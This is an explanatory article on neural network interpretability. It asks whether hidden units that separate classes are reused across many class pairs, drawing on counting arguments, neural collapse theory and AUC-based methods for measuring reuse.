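# Are the Hidden Units That Separate Classes Reused Across Many Class Pairs? Evidence and Measurement

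## Hidden units, class pairs and what reuse means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to "cat" or "truck", or a handwritten mark to one of the ten digits. A neural network classifier does this with many small, simple parts called hidden units, many of which respond more to some classes than to others. A network with K classes must distinguish K(K−1)/2 pairs of classes, which is 45 pairs for ten classes and 499,500 for a thousand. The layer that feeds the final decision commonly has a few hundred or a few thousand units, so at least some units must help separate more than one pair. The extent of this sharing is much less obvious. The same accuracy could come from a few units that account for most of the separation between every pair, or from thousands that each contribute a little to every pair.

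### From an input to class scores

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer is a set of units that take the previous layer's output as their input. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training adjusts the weights and biases in many small steps to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and their units are the hidden units.

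The most popular choice for the simple function is the ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, according to *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The ReLU keeps positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with 0. Without a nonlinear function like this, the hidden layers would collapse into a single step, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. With the ReLU, a unit is "on" for an input if its activation is above 0 and "off" if it is 0.

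In networks that process images, many units are convolutional filters. A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, which produces a map of activations. Taking the map's average or maximum reduces it to one number per input, so what follows also applies to filters.

The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer, and it gets most of the attention below because the step after it is so simple. For a network with one hidden layer, *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) writes the whole computation as

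z = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input, W₁ holds one row of weights for each hidden unit, W₂ holds one row for each class, and b₁ and b₂ are the biases. The list z contains one score per class, and the highest score wins. A deeper network has more steps in the middle but ends the same way, with a weighted sum of the penultimate activations for each class. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) treats each class's row of weights as a template: provided the templates are of similar length, a class scores highly when the pattern of activations lies close to its template.

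Suppose a penultimate layer has only two units, one that is on for animals and one that is on for cats, and the classes are cat, dog, ship and truck. The output layer's weights on the animal unit are +1 for cat and dog and −1 for ship and truck. Its weights on the cat unit are +2 for cat, −2 for dog and 0 for ship and truck. The biases are 0 for cat, 1 for dog and 2 each for ship and truck. If a photograph of a cat gives the animal unit an activation of 2 and the cat unit an activation of 1.5, the cat score is 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, the dog score is 2 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the ship and truck scores are each −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. If a photograph of a dog gives activations of 2 and 0, the scores are 2 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 each for ship and truck, so the network predicts dog. A photograph of a ship activates neither unit, so the scores equal the biases. Ship and truck tie at 2, and the network needs another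 unit to separate them.

"Cat" scored higher than "dog" on the cat photograph because of the cat unit, which the two classes weight differently. The animal unit added 2 to both scores, so it didn't affect the gap between them. In general, the choice between two classes depends only on the difference between their scores, and a unit affects that difference only as far as the two classes weight it differently. Many classifiers also report probabilities, usually computed with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The ratio of two classes' softmax probabilities also depends only on the difference between their scores. In the example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, scores of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog become probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%. Chicken is about 3.3 times as probable as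 cat because its score is 1.2 higher, whatever the score for dog. So a classifier with K classes contains, in effect, K(K−1)/2 two-class classifiers, which all use the same penultimate units.

### One unit, several class pairs

A class pair is any two of the K classes. A unit separates a pair if its activation alone is enough to tell inputs of one class from inputs of the other. The four classes above make six pairs, and the animal unit and the cat unit separate different ones:

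| Pair | Animal unit (on for cat and dog) | Cat unit (on for cat only) |
|---|---|---|
| cat–dog | no | yes |
| cat–ship | yes | yes |
| cat–truck | yes | yes |
| dog–ship | yes | no |
| dog–truck | yes | no |
| ship–truck | no | no |
| Pairs separated | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

A unit's class split divides the classes into those for which the unit is on and those for which it is off. The split determines the unit's column, because the unit separates two classes exactly when they are on opposite sides. For units that are cleanly on or off, this makes it unnecessary to test each pair separately.

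The three pairs that the cat unit separates all include cat, so they reflect a single distinction, cat against everything else, counted three times. The four pairs that the animal unit separates include cat–ship and dog–truck, which have no class in common (disjoint pairs). Separating disjoint pairs is closer to what people usually mean by reuse. A count that ignores this difference will make a layer of single-class specialists look more shared than it is.

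A unit with a wide split doesn't have to match a category that people would recognize. For example, a unit that is on for cats and trucks and off for dogs and ships separates four pairs, as many as the animal unit does, and these include the disjoint pairs cat–dog and ship–truck.

Real units rarely separate classes this cleanly. A unit may be on for most cats and a few dogs, or on for both but more strongly for cats, so separation is a matter of degree and needs a score. The on/off picture is still a reasonable place to start. *DNNs as Layers of Cooperating Classifiers* (Davel, Theunissen and colleagues, 2020) uses it to describe ReLU networks, in which each hidden node is either active or inactive for a given input. One can treat each node as a small classifier with its own evidence about the input's class.

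A network can be designed to keep the sharing of hidden units to a minimum. *Neural-Network Techniques for Visual Mining Clinical Electroencephalograms* describes one for recordings of brain activity, with one hidden neuron for each pair of classes, or r(r−1)/2 neurons for r classes. Each neuron learns only from examples of its own two classes, and the output neuron for a class reads the r−1 neurons that involve it. Even here, the match between neurons and pairs is guaranteed only in training and wiring. A neuron trained to separate class 1 from class 2 still produces some output for class 3, and that output could also separate class 3 from class 1.

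*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) distinguishes local from distributed representations. A local representation uses one computing element for each thing represented. In a distributed one, a pattern over many elements represents each thing, and each element helps represent many things. Ordinary training rewards correct scores and requires neither way of dividing the work among units.

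### Breadth, concentration and reliance

"Are the separating units reused?" runs together three claims that can come apart.

A unit's *breadth* is the share of all class pairs that it separates. The animal unit's breadth is four sixths. *Concentration* describes a whole layer, and it is high when a few units account for most of the layer's total separation. *Reliance* on a unit means that ablating it, by switching it off or fixing its activation, changes the network's decisions.

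Units can all be broad without the separation being concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a layer has 99 units and the same four classes, with 33 units on for cat and dog, 33 on for cat and ship, and 33 on for cat and truck. Each unit separates four of the six pairs, and exactly two of the three kinds of unit separate any given pair. All 99 units are broad, but each holds only about 1% of the layer's separation, so a search for the key units would return an arbitrary list.

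The units in the same layer are also broad, but the network doesn't rely on any single one. If the output layer spreads its weight evenly over the copies, switching off one unit removes a thirty-third of what its kind contributes to the scores, too little to change an answer. Ablating the units one at a time might therefore suggest that none of them matters, even though the network computes its answers entirely from them.

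*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) discusses several ways for on/off neurons to represent coloured shapes. One is a dense code that uses as few neurons as possible, just as four bits can represent sixteen numbers. Suppose four neurons represent sixteen classes, with a different on/off pattern for each class. Every neuron is on for eight classes and off for the other eight, so each separates 64 of the 120 pairs, a little over half. As in the previous layer, all the units are equally broad, but ablating one has the opposite result because this layer has no spare copies. For each neuron, eight pairs of classes differ in that neuron alone, so removing it makes the two classes in each of those pairs indistinguishable.

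Separation can be concentrated in a few units even when each of them separates few class pairs. Suppose there are ten classes and a layer of 100 units. Ten of the units are each active for a single class, and the other 90 respond to every class alike. Those ten units then account for all of the separation, but each separates only the nine of the 45 pairs that include its own class. A plot of total separation per unit would show ten high values and 90 at zero, which is easy to misread as a few general-purpose units separating all the classes.

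A unit can also separate a pair perfectly without the network using it for that pair. If a penultimate unit has equal weights for cat and dog, it adds the same amount to both scores and so doesn't affect the choice between them, no matter how well its activation distinguishes cats from dogs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this a general principle for interpretability research: information that an observer can recover from a representation may play no part in producing the behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) similarly distinguishes between asking what information is present and asking what information is used.

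Reliance without separation, where a classifier depends on a unit that does not itself separate the classes, needs only two units. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes one channel that carries a signal plus a disturbance, s + d, and another that carries only the disturbance, d. Subtracting the second from the first recovers s exactly. For example, s could be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and d could be the brightness of the photograph, which ranges from 1 to 10 and is unrelated to the animal. A cat in dim light (d = 2) then gives activations of 3 and 2, and a dog in bright light (d = 8) gives 7 and 8. The first unit separates the classes poorly by itself, since it is higher for this dog than for this cat. The second doesn't separate them at all, because brightness has the same spread for both animals. But the first minus the second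 is +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, so a classifier that uses this difference starts making mistakes if the second unit is switched off.

Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) defines a suppressor as a variable that is itself uninformative about the target but is statistically related to something informative, and it suggests lighting and weather as likely suppressors in image classification. Ranking units by how well each separates classes will place a pure suppressor last.

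### Why the answer matters

People who try to understand a trained network often begin with its units, because they can record, label and switch off each one. How useful a label such as "cat unit" is depends on the breadth of the units, their concentration, and how closely reliance matches separation. If most units are narrow, a list of labels comes close to an inventory of what the network distinguishes. If most are broad, a unit found while studying cats and dogs may be just as involved in telling ships from trucks, and a change made to repair one confusion can cause another. Concentration determines whether reading a few dozen units is a reasonable shortcut or misses most of the layer. If the units the network relies on are very different from those that best separate classes, the units that look most informative are the wrong ones to inspect first. Whether single neurons match single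 concepts is an old question. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) describes it as still fundamental in both neuroscience and artificial intelligence, and takes its title from neuroscience's name for a hypothetical cell that responds to only one concept.

Few studies ask directly whether hidden units are reused across class pairs. *Autoencoder Node Saliency* (2017) comes close. It ranks the 256 hidden nodes of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input, by how well each node separates two chosen digits, such as 4 and 9. Each pair gets its own ranking, so measuring reuse would also require checking whether the same nodes rank highly for many pairs. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on other questions: how few on/off codes can label a set of classes, how much of a network can be deleted, and whether units that favour one class help accuracy. The measures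 used in that research do not directly measure reuse. Class selectivity, for example, measures how much more strongly a unit responds to one class than to the others on average, so the animal unit scores lower than the cat unit even though it separates more pairs.

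## What counting and theory predict about shared units

Some sharing of units follows from arithmetic alone. An on/off unit that is on for m of the K classes separates every pair with one class on each side of its split. There are m choices for the first class and K−m for the second, so the unit separates m(K−m) pairs. For ten classes, which make 45 pairs, the possibilities are:

| Classes on the smaller side of the split | Pairs separated | Breadth | Number of such splits |
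|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 36% | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 47% | 120 |
| 4 | 24 | 53% | 210 |
| 5 | 25 | 56% | 126 |

A unit that is on for nine of the ten classes belongs in the first row because it separates the same pairs as a unit that is on only for the tenth.

So any on/off unit that separates any classes has a breadth between 20% and 56%. Only ten of the 511 splits single out one class, and a split picked at random separates about half of the pairs on average, which is near the top of that range. An average breadth of 50% in a trained layer would therefore not by itself be evidence that training favours sharing.

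Very few units are enough to separate every pair of classes. A set of n on/off units has 2ⁿ possible patterns, and each class needs its own, so the smallest number of units that can separate K classes is log₂ K rounded up. The dense code of four neurons for sixteen classes is one example. Ten classes also need four units, because three give only eight patterns, and a thousand classes need ten. One way to separate ten classes with four units is to number the classes 0 to 9 in binary and assign one unit to each binary place. The units then separate 16, 24, 24 and 25 pairs, and together they cover all 45.

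A layer like that may no longer separate every pair if a unit fails. Suppose instead that at least r different units must separate each pair. Ten classes then require at least 45r separations in total, and each unit separates at most 25 pairs, so the layer needs at least 45r/25 = 1.8r units. For r = 1 this is weaker than the previous bound (two units rather than four), but it becomes the stronger bound as r grows. For any even number of classes K, the bound is 2r(K−1)/K, which is always below 2r.

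### Codes with spare units

Dietterich and Bakiri (1995), in *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes*, built classifiers on this arithmetic. They give each class a codeword, a string of bits, and train a separate two-way classifier for each bit. For a new input, the classifiers produce a string, and the prediction is the class whose codeword differs from that string in the fewest bits. If every two codewords differ in at least d bits, the prediction is still correct with up to (d−1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down. The usual scheme of one output per class has d = 2, so it can't correct any wrong bits.

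Their example code for the ten digits has 15 bits and a minimum distance of seven, so it tolerates three wrong bits. The bound above requires at least 1.8 × 7 = 12.6, or 13 bits, so the code is within two bits of the shortest possible. Ten of its bits divide the digits five against five, four divide them three against seven, and one separates the digit 1 from the rest. Together, the bits separate pairs of digits 250 + 84 + 9 = 343 times, and a minimum of seven for each of the 45 pairs requires 315.

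In Dietterich and Bakiri's tests on a range of tasks, error-correcting output codes generalized better than one output per class, for both neural networks and decision trees. The method depends on errors in different bits being fairly independent, so they avoid columns that are identical or exact opposites. Redundancy in a hidden layer raises the same problem. Thirty-three copies of one unit count as 33 separations of a pair, but an input that causes an error in one copy may well cause it in all of them.

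These codes were designed for the outputs. Ordinary classifiers are trained without prescribed codes for their hidden units, although some researchers add training terms that push hidden layers into binary codes. Small networks can also learn overlapping codes without these terms. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained networks to evaluate logical formulas, then read the codes from the weights. Each feature used its own set of neurons, and the sets overlapped. Such overlap is one explanation of superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons. Most of the networks had a single hidden layer, and accuracy broke down when the formulas grew too large for the codes to fit.

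A ten-class classifier with hundreds of hidden units can separate every pair of classes using only one-class units, each of which is on for a single class. Nine of them separate all 45 pairs, since the tenth class is identified by all nine being off. In general, n one-class units can distinguish n + 1 classes, so a layer of 512 on/off units that distinguishes 1,000 classes must include some wider splits, with at least two classes on each side. Some reuse is unavoidable in both cases, because even a one-class unit separates K−1 pairs. But the ten-class layer doesn't need to reuse units across disjoint pairs, so finding such reuse there would reveal something about the training or the data.

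All these counts treat units as on or off. A single unit with graded activations could in principle separate all 45 pairs by giving each class its own level. *The Sign Code* (2026) suggests that real networks rely much more on whether units are on or off than on their exact levels. The paper examines which side of zero each unit's weighted sum falls on, including in networks with smooth activation functions, and finds that these signs alone can recover the full model's accuracy. Flipping 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to chance. Replacing every magnitude while keeping the signs did far less damage, and almost none in residual networks, whose layers add their output to their input.

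### Neural collapse and the case for one class per unit

A layer with more units than classes can arrange them in many ways, and counting alone can't determine which arrangements training favours. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) reports the best-known pattern, which appeared when classifiers were trained beyond the point where they stopped making errors on the training data. The penultimate activations for each class shrank towards their class mean. Measured from the overall mean, the class means became equally long and spread out at the widest possible equal angles. The output weights lined up with these means, and the network in effect chose the class with the nearest mean. For three classes the means form an equilateral triangle, and for four a regular tetrahedron. For K classes, the cosine of the angle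 between any two means is −1/(K−1).

Under neural collapse, the layer as a whole separates every pair equally well. The role of any single unit remains open, because rotating the whole arrangement changes each unit's activations but none of the lengths or angles. Here are two versions of the same tetrahedron, with each unit's mean activation after centring:

| Class | Version A (three units) | Version B (four units) |
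|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1, 1 | 1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Dog | 1, −1, −1 | −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| Ship | −1, 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5, 1.5, −0.5 |
| Truck | −1, −1, 1 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 1.5 |

In both versions, every class mean has a squared length of 3, and every pair of class means has an inner product of −1 (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Standard measures of collapse are therefore the same for both. But each unit in version A separates two classes from the other two, while each unit in version B separates one class from the other three.

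If the class means of a layer of ReLU units are mutually orthogonal before any centring, no unit can have a positive mean for two classes, which is to say that the class means have disjoint supports. The inner product of two class means is the sum, over units, of the product of each unit's two means. ReLU activations can't be negative, so neither can these products, and their sum is 0 only if every product is 0. A mean of 0 also implies that the unit is off for every training input of that class, since there are no negative activations to cancel positive ones. Every unit that is active on any training input would then be active for only one class, and so have the lowest possible breadth.

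The weak point is the assumption that the class means are orthogonal before centring, which standard neural collapse doesn't imply. Adding 1 to every activation in version A gives means of (2, 2, 2) for cat, (2, 0, 0) for dog, (0, 2, 0) for ship and (0, 0, 2) for truck. These means are non-negative and centre to the same tetrahedron, yet every unit is on for two classes.

Tirer and Bruna (2022), in *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, proved the missing step for a simplified model. An unconstrained features model leaves out the earlier layers and treats their activations as free variables, because a large network can produce almost any activations for its training data. Solving the model means finding the values that minimize the training loss plus a penalty on large weights and activations. In this version, the free activations feed into two layers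 of weights with a ReLU between them, there are no biases, and the loss is the mean squared error. The best ReLU activations are then non-negative and mutually orthogonal, provided that the ReLU does not change the nuclear norm of the activation matrix, a measure of its size. This condition held in all their numerical experiments, but they did not prove that it always does.

Biases could change the answer. In the simpler model without a ReLU, Tirer and Bruna show that a free bias makes the class means sum to zero, and earlier work had found the centred form for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Tirer and Bruna also trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the MNIST handwritten digits, once with squared error and no bias and once with cross-entropy and biases. Both times they compared the centred means with the tetrahedron-like form, which can't show whether each unit serves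 one class.

*Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) gives a later proof based on real training dynamics. The proof covers a network with one hidden ReLU layer, trained with cross-entropy and no penalty on its weights. If the initial weights are small enough, the class means end up non-negative and orthogonal. Early in training, while the weights are still small, each unit's weights turn towards particular training inputs, which removes the overlap between classes.

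This result requires a strong condition on the data, along with further conditions on the initial weights. Any two inputs of the same class must be positively correlated, and any two of different classes must be negatively correlated. Raw pixel brightnesses can't satisfy this, because they are non-negative and so their inner products are never negative. Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfies the condition approximately. It seems to describe harder image datasets poorly, especially similar classes such as cats and dogs.

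The argument also fails for newer ResNets and transformers that apply layer normalization before the output. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that the best solutions for these networks approach neural collapse as depth grows. But layer normalization shifts each input's activations to an average of zero across units, so some activations must be negative and orthogonality no longer implies disjoint supports. The paper reduces these networks to a simplified model in which any arrangement with the right geometry can be optimal, whichever classes its units divide.

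### Cheaper solutions with shared units

Even for plain ReLU layers without biases, giving each class its own unit does not always minimize the loss. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2024) extends an existing many-layer version of the unconstrained features model from two classes to any number and constructs a solution with a lower loss. That solution has a lower rank, which is the number of independent directions that the class means occupy. Ten orthogonal class means, for example, have rank ten. A penalty on the weights of many successive layers acts roughly like a penalty on rank, so describing the ten classes with fewer independent quantities reduces the penalty.

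For ten classes, the construction needs five kinds of unit in its middle layers. Each class corresponds to a different pair of letters from A to E (AB, AC, AD and so on to DE), and each kind of unit corresponds to one letter. The unit for A, for example, is on for AB, AC, AD and AE. Each unit is on for four classes and off for the other six, so it separates 24 of the 45 class pairs.

In the last hidden layer, each unit assigns −1 to two of the letters and +1 to the other three. Its input for a class is proportional to the sum of that class's two letters. If D and E have −1, the sum is 2 for AB, AC and BC, 0 for the six classes with one letter from each group, and −2 for DE. The ReLU keeps only the positive sums, so the unit is on for three classes and off for the other seven, which separates 21 pairs. In recordings of trained image classifiers, some filters also serve about three labels,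 but the number in this construction depends on how many classes there are. With 45 classes, the same construction has last-layer units that are on for 28.

The letters are arbitrary labels. The model treats all classes as interchangeable, so AB and AC need not resemble each other, and the sharing arises only from the penalty on the weights. Súkeník and colleagues prove that this solution beats one with neural collapse in every layer when there are at least ten classes and three layers of weights after the free activations, or at least six classes and four or more such layers. *Deep Neural Collapse Is Provably Optimal for the Deep Unconstrained Features Model* (2023) had proved that neural collapse is optimal at any depth, but only for two classes, which form a single pair and so leave no other pair in which to reuse a unit.

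Gradient descent finds solutions of this kind. Súkeník and colleagues attached a few fully connected layers to an image network and trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a penalty on the weights of those layers and on the activations that enter them. The class means in the middle layers had rank five or six. Because the activations there were also non-negative, some units in those layers must have served several classes. If every unit served at most one class, the means would have disjoint supports and a rank of at least nine (nine rather than ten because one class could have all units off). The last hidden layer is less clear, because the final ReLU can restore the rank to ten whether or not classes share units.

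With the standard penalty on all weights, the rank in a middle layer was between five and seven on MNIST and eight or nine on CIFAR-10. These runs used heavy weight decay, the setting that controls the penalty. It was 0.04 on MNIST, compared with 0.0005 in the MNIST experiment by Tirer and Bruna. In the simplified model, light weight decay and wide layers often led to neural collapse, even though neural collapse had a higher loss.

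*The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (Garrod and Keating, 2024) extends the low-rank result to cross-entropy and offers an explanation for why collapse still appears. Collapsed solutions are not generally the best ones, but they outnumber the alternatives among the solutions where training can settle. The 2025 theorem on residual networks and transformers also limits the low-rank result, because near-collapse is optimal for those architectures. The case for sharing units is therefore strongest for plain stacks of layers with heavy weight decay.

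### Codes that depend on the activation function

van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, ask directly which classes activate each unit. They call this set the unit's code, and it is the same thing as a class split. Their theory describes typical solutions among all the weight settings that fit the training data, in the limit of very wide layers and very large datasets. The form of the solution depends on the activation function:

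- Linear units produce an analog code, in which every unit responds to every class with a different strength.
- Sigmoidal units, whose activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1, produce a redundant code, in which large groups of units share the same split.
- ReLU units produce a sparse code, in which a few very active units serve one class each and the rest carry almost no information about the task.

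In the main example, a layer of 500 units had to distinguish three classes. With sigmoidal units, most were on for two of the three classes, and a few were on for all three. With ReLU units, three units accounted for nearly all the separation between classes. The sigmoidal layer used far more units to separate the classes, but in both layers each unit that separated classes separated two pairs. This is because a unit that is on for two of three classes separates the same pairs as a unit that is on only for the third. Dietterich and Bakiri had noted that three classes allow only three useful splits, each of which separates one class from the other two. A toy task with three classes therefore can't show whether units tend to make broad splits.

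The codes also depend on the details of training and architecture. In the sigmoidal layer, the target value for wrong classes determined which splits appeared. At 0.1 there were units for single classes as well as pairs, and by 0.4 the single-class units had disappeared. The ReLU theory covers one hidden layer. In simulations with two hidden layers, three units again stood out, but the others also carried a weak signal about the classes. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky think researchers had not seen such clear codes before because the codes depend on a weight penalty that changes with dataset size, which is not common practice.

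Research on neurons that represent separate factors, such as an object's shape and colour, has also found a general tendency that can depend on small details of the data. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) argues that non-negative activations combined with a penalty on activity make individual neurons selective for single factors. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) gives conditions under which neurons that mix factors use less energy than specialized ones. In its experiments, removing a single data point changed the best solution from specialized neurons to mixed ones.

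### Why shared pathways may learn faster

The speed of learning is a separate reason to expect sharing. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) studies networks in which gates switch whole pathways on or off for each input and everything else is linear. Its main task has M kinds of input and M kinds of output, with M² routes between them. A network can solve the task perfectly either by giving each route its own pathway or by sending many routes through the same hidden layer.

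Shared and dedicated pathways learn at different speeds because the training signal for a weight is summed over all the routes that pass through it. If P routes share a hidden layer, the growth equation for that layer's weights contains the factor P/M², where M is the number of kinds of input and also the number of kinds of output. When M is ten, the factor is 1 for a fully shared layer and 0.01 for a dedicated one. When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared ones reduce the error first, which leaves little error for the dedicated ones to learn from. Saxe and colleagues call this a neural race. Shared pathways dominated reliably only when training covered at least about 40% of the routes and the initial weights were small. With large initial weights, the network solved its training tasks with features that stayed close to random.

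By analogy, a unit that separates animals from vehicles could learn from cats, dogs, ships and trucks at once, and so learn faster than units that serve single classes. The analogy is imperfect because the routes are separate tasks rather than class pairs, and the researchers chose the gates instead of letting training find them.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, removed the second limitation for one family of tasks. Their ReLU networks receive an object and a context and must produce the object's properties, some of which apply only in that context. In tasks with three, four or five contexts, one group of hidden units was always on, and each remaining unit was on in all contexts but one, so no unit specialized in a single context. For the three-context task, they prove that this arrangement learns faster than any other such a network could use. A similar pattern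 appeared with a second hidden layer.

Jarvis and colleagues describe this as a bias towards reusing units that grows with the number of contexts. In terms of separation, though, this arrangement is the narrowest possible. A unit that is on in four of five contexts separates four of the ten context pairs, the same number as a specialist that is on in only one. The units are reused in that they contribute to the output in many contexts, which matters for what happens when one removes them. The theory is also practical only when a few groups of units can describe the whole network, as the researchers acknowledge.

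### Where real networks depart from the theory

Most of these results assume equally common classes, which few datasets outside research have. *The Geometry of Multiclass Classification* (2026) notes in its review of the field that the derived geometry depends on the constraints, the model of the features and, for unbalanced data, the class distribution. According to *The Sign Code*, modern networks also rarely use the ReLU, and popular replacements such as GELU and SiLU allow slightly negative activations. With these replacements, orthogonal class means can overlap, because small negative products cancel positive ones.

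The one-class argument also applies at most to layers near the output. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) measured several ReLU networks on five image datasets and found that the angles between class means widen gradually with depth. Earlier layers are further from the orthogonal arrangement, so their units are less constrained to respond to only one class.

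Finally, neural collapse describes the training data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 did not show the same collapse on test images. A unit that is on for only one class of training images may therefore respond to several classes of new images.

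## How to measure reuse from activations

Measuring reuse requires running a trained classifier on labelled inputs held out from training and recording each unit's activation for each input. The first step is to build a table with one row per unit and one column per class pair. Each entry is a separation score, which measures how well that unit alone tells the two classes apart. With 512 units and ten classes, which form 45 pairs, the table has 512 × 45 = 23,040 scores. The second step is to summarize the table as breadth, coverage, redundancy and concentration. The third is to check whether the same summaries could arise without real reuse.

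### Scoring one unit on one pair

The best default score is the AUC. If x is the unit's activation for a random input from one class and y its activation for a random input from the other, then

AUC = P(x > y) + ½ P(x = y)

AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it is the area under a plot of hit rate against false-alarm rate at every threshold. A unit that is lower for cats than for dogs is as informative as one that is higher, so the separation score S is the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC. S ranges from 0.5 for no separation to 1 for perfect separation.

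In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues use the AUC to find the concept that a neuron detects best. Their method, INVERT, compares the neuron's activations on images that show a concept with its activations on all other images. Each output neuron of a classifier stands for a known class, so INVERT's labels for these neurons can be checked. On three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, INVERT named the right class for 73% to 87% of the output neurons. The method of *Network Dissection* (2017), which compares a neuron's activation map with outlined regions of the image, did so for less than 20%.

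Unlike the formula above, INVERT's formula gives no credit for ties. This makes little difference for activations that rarely tie, but ReLU units often tie at 0. A dead unit, which is off for every input, would get an AUC of 0 under INVERT's formula, and taking the larger of AUC and 1 − AUC would then score it as a perfect separator. With half credit for ties, it correctly gets 0.5.

INVERT also measures how well a unit separates one concept from everything else, not how well it separates two classes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. One test randomly deleted half of the concept's positive labels, which should lower the score. With INVERT's version of the AUC, the score fell noticeably for only 53% of real neurons. Such failures occurred mainly because the concepts were rare. If a unit is on for exactly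 one class in a thousand, deleting half of that class's labels lowers its AUC from 1 to 0.99975. In a comparison of two equally common classes, the same deletion lowers it to 0.83. Scoring one pair at a time, with equal numbers of inputs per class, therefore avoids most of the problem.

The bias towards rare concepts also affects one of INVERT's findings. Bykov and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from each of four ImageNet models and found that the concept with the highest AUC was usually a single class. This is weak evidence for one-class units, because a unit that is on for 20 of the 1,000 classes already scores 0.99 for any one of them. A little noise can then make a single class the highest-scoring concept for a much broader unit.

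Three other scores are common:

- The standardized mean difference d′ is the gap between the two class means in units of their typical spread: d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2), where μ is a class's mean activation and σ its standard deviation.
- The Fisher ratio is (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (σ₁² + σ₂²). It equals d′²/2, so it ranks units in the same order.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, or KS, is the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the shares of the two classes that fall below the threshold. With equally common classes, the best single threshold classifies a share (1 + KS)/2 of inputs correctly.

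If both classes have normally distributed activations with the same spread, all of these scores agree on which unit is better. The AUC is then Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Real activations can break the agreement:

| Activations for the two classes | S | d′ | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on for one class, with a spread as large as the mean; always off for the other | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |
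| At 10 for a fifth of one class and otherwise off; always off for the other | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Near 5 for one class; near 0 for half of the other and near 10 for the rest | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Normal with equal means, but one class has three times the spread | 0.50 | 0 | 0.24 |

The first row matters most for ReLU layers. The unit separates the classes without error, but the formula for normal distributions would convert its d′ of 1.41 to an AUC of 0.84, and the unit would fail a threshold of 0.9. In the third row, the AUC misses a unit that separates the classes perfectly with two thresholds but not with one. KS partly detects this separation. It makes sense to use the AUC throughout, compute KS as well, and plot the activations of any unit for which the two measures conflict sharply.

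For convolutional filters, Bykov and colleagues average each filter's activation map by default. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026), which studies a network that takes DNA sequences as input, uses the maximum over positions instead. The choice can change the result, because a filter that responds at 10 in one position of a 7 × 7 map and at 0 elsewhere has about the same average as a filter that responds at 0.2 everywhere, but its maximum is fifty times as large. Many networks average each map before the output layer. In those networks, the average is the output layer's input, so it is the natural value to score.

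### Summarizing the table

Choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and say that unit u separates pair p if S(u, p) is at least that high. With P class pairs in total, three of the summaries are simple counts:

- Breadth of a unit = (number of pairs that the unit separates) / P
- Redundancy of a pair = number of units that separate the pair
- Coverage of a set of units = (number of pairs that at least one unit in the set separates) / P

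A greedy method starts with the broadest unit, then repeatedly adds the unit that separates the most pairs not yet covered. Plotting coverage against the number of units shows how few are enough. The method doesn't always find the smallest possible set, but it is quick and usually comes close. For ten classes, the measured curve can be compared with two others. The best possible on/off units cover 25, 37, 43 and then all 45 pairs, while one-class units cover 9, 17, 24, 30, 35, 39, 42, 44 and then 45. A measured curve near the first means that a few units with wide splits separate most of the pairs.

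Coverage by a single unit is fragile, so one can also measure the share of class pairs that at least r units separate. *CellCover Defines Marker Gene Panels Capturing Developmental Progression* uses a similar idea to choose marker genes. It looks for a small panel of genes such that nearly all cells of a given type express at least d of them. It calls d the covering depth and the share of cells the covering rate. The same optimization would work for units, with class pairs in place of cells.

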